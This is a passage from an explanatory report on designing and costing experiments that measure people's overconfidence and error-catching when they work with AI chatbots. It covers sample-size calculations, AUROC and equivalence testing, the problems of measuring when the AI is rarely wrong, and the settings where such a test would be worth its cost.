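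The two groups' AUROCs are harder to compare, because a difference may only reflect how well each group did the task. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) raises the same problem for AI models. This matters less to the firm than it would to a psychologist, because the firm can use informative confidence ratings to choose what to recheck, regardless of why they are informative.

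In the unaided test, it matters that people make their prediction before they see the questions, because the questions can make them realize how little they know. The firm would also have to supervise the test or record screens, because many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI when they weren't supposed to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends such monitoring, along with using the same model version throughout the study and registering the analysis in advance.

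### How many people it takes

The number of people needed to compare overestimation in two groups is approximately

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the given size. s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of overestimation in the two groups. In the second law school experiment, the results that Fernandes and colleagues report imply standard deviations of about 3.3 problems with AI and 4.8 without it. Detecting a difference of one problem out of 20 therefore takes

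7.85 × (3.27² + 4.77²) ÷ 1² ≈ 260 people per group

Halving the difference quadruples the number, to about 1,050.

| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| Overestimation with and without AI, difference of 1 problem | 260 |
| Overestimation with and without AI, difference of half a problem | 1,050 |
| Overestimation with two versions of an AI tool, difference of 1 problem | 170 |
| AUROC, difference of 0.05, 20 questions each | 80 |
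| AUROC, difference of 0.05, 6 questions each | 960 |

Comparing two versions of a tool takes fewer people because estimation errors varied less among people with AI. The AUROC figures for 20 questions use the spread in the first law school experiment, and those for six questions use the spread in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The six-question test needs so many people partly because AUROC is imprecise with so few questions, and partly because it can't be calculated for the nearly half of learners who got all six right or all six wrong. Asking more questions therefore costs much less than recruiting more people.

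These numbers also assume the usual 5% significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the 260 to about 445.

A firm that wants to show that AI does no harm can't just point to the lack of a significant difference, since a small study will often fail to find one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and check whether the data rule it out. By a rough calculation, the second law school experiment rules out a change in overestimation of one problem, but doesn't quite rule out a change of half a problem.

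*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial of a laboratory protocol with volunteers. It concludes that seeking statistical power doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommends describing what happens in detail instead, including the number and type of mistakes.

This is a sensible approach for a small firm. If six analysts each see ten of the chatbot's errors, the firm gets 60 observations, enough to estimate the share caught to within about 13 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if some analysts are much better at catching errors than others. But six people's average overestimation would be uncertain by more than three problems in either direction. The firm would also see which kinds of error its analysts miss, which is probably more useful than either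 number.

### When the AI is almost always right

Suppose analysts with a chatbot get 98% of their answers right. On a 20-question test, the average analyst makes

20 × 0.02 = 0.4 errors

An analyst who always says "all 20" will overestimate by only 0.4 on average, about a tenth of the overestimation in the law school experiments. This analyst would look nearly perfectly calibrated without having thought about any of the answers.

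Sensitivity becomes almost impossible to measure. The chance of getting all 20 questions right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so two thirds of analysts would have no wrong answers and therefore no AUROC. Another 27% would have exactly one wrong answer, so their AUROC would depend entirely on how confident they were in that answer compared with the rest. Getting ten errors from each analyst at this 2% error rate would take 500 questions.

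Recruiting more people has limited benefit because chatbots tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions. A group of 260 analysts would make about 104 errors, but if most of them came from one question, the firm would learn only whether its analysts can spot that particular mistake. The firm should therefore give different analysts different questions and include a part where errors are common.

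The answer key also has to be very accurate. Shi and colleagues required the official answers in their datasets to be at least 90% accurate, which was reasonable because the models they tested were wrong on about a third of the items. But suppose the key is wrong on 10% of questions and the chatbot is wrong on a different 2%. The chatbot will then disagree with the key on 12% of questions and be right in five out of six of those cases. Analysts who accepted its correct answers in those cases would be scored as having missed errors.

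Comparing overestimation with and without AI would also become misleading. People who score 19.6 out of 20 have almost no room to overestimate their score, so AI would seem to have eliminated overconfidence.

Measuring overestimation on ordinary work is of little use when the AI is this accurate. Whether people catch the rare errors can still matter a great deal, because a firm that produces a million answers a year at 98% accuracy gets 20,000 of them wrong. The later unaided test is also still useful, because analysts who almost never see the chatbot fail rarely find out what they can do without it.

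### Where the test would be worth its cost

The full test is most useful when many people do similar work, their answers can be scored, and they decide for themselves when to check the AI.

| Setting | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading scans with AI | Full test | They decide when to overrule the AI, and missed errors can harm patients |
| Trainees who will later work alone | Mainly the unaided test | They need to know whether they have learned the job |
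| People who monitor AI agents for unsafe actions | Mainly errors caught | Unsafe actions are rare, so overall accuracy reveals little |
| Clerks who must check every answer against a source | Errors caught | Their confidence doesn't determine what they check |
| Ten analysts at a small firm | A small exercise in catching errors | There are too few people to compare averages |
| People choosing a film or drafting an invitation | Nothing | Mistakes are cheap, and users soon find out whether they like the result |

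Whether the test is worth its cost depends partly on how much work the firm does with AI. Suppose the firm pays 520 people $40 an hour for two hours, which costs about $42,000, not counting the time it takes to prepare the questions. Suppose also that it produces 100,000 answers a year, the AI gets 5,000 of them (5%) wrong, and each error that people miss costs $100. If the test leads the firm to make a change that helps people catch 500 more of those errors, the firm saves $50,000 a year. At a firm that produces 10,000 answers a year, the same rate of improvement saves only $5,000. The test saves nothing if the firm wouldn't change anything in response to the result.

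Small firms could share the cost of testing. A developer that sells the same tool to 500 accounting firms could run the full test once, using typical accounting questions and staff from several of its customers, and publish the results. Each firm could then show a handful of its own accountants some of the tool's known errors and check whether they catch about as many as the staff in the full test did.
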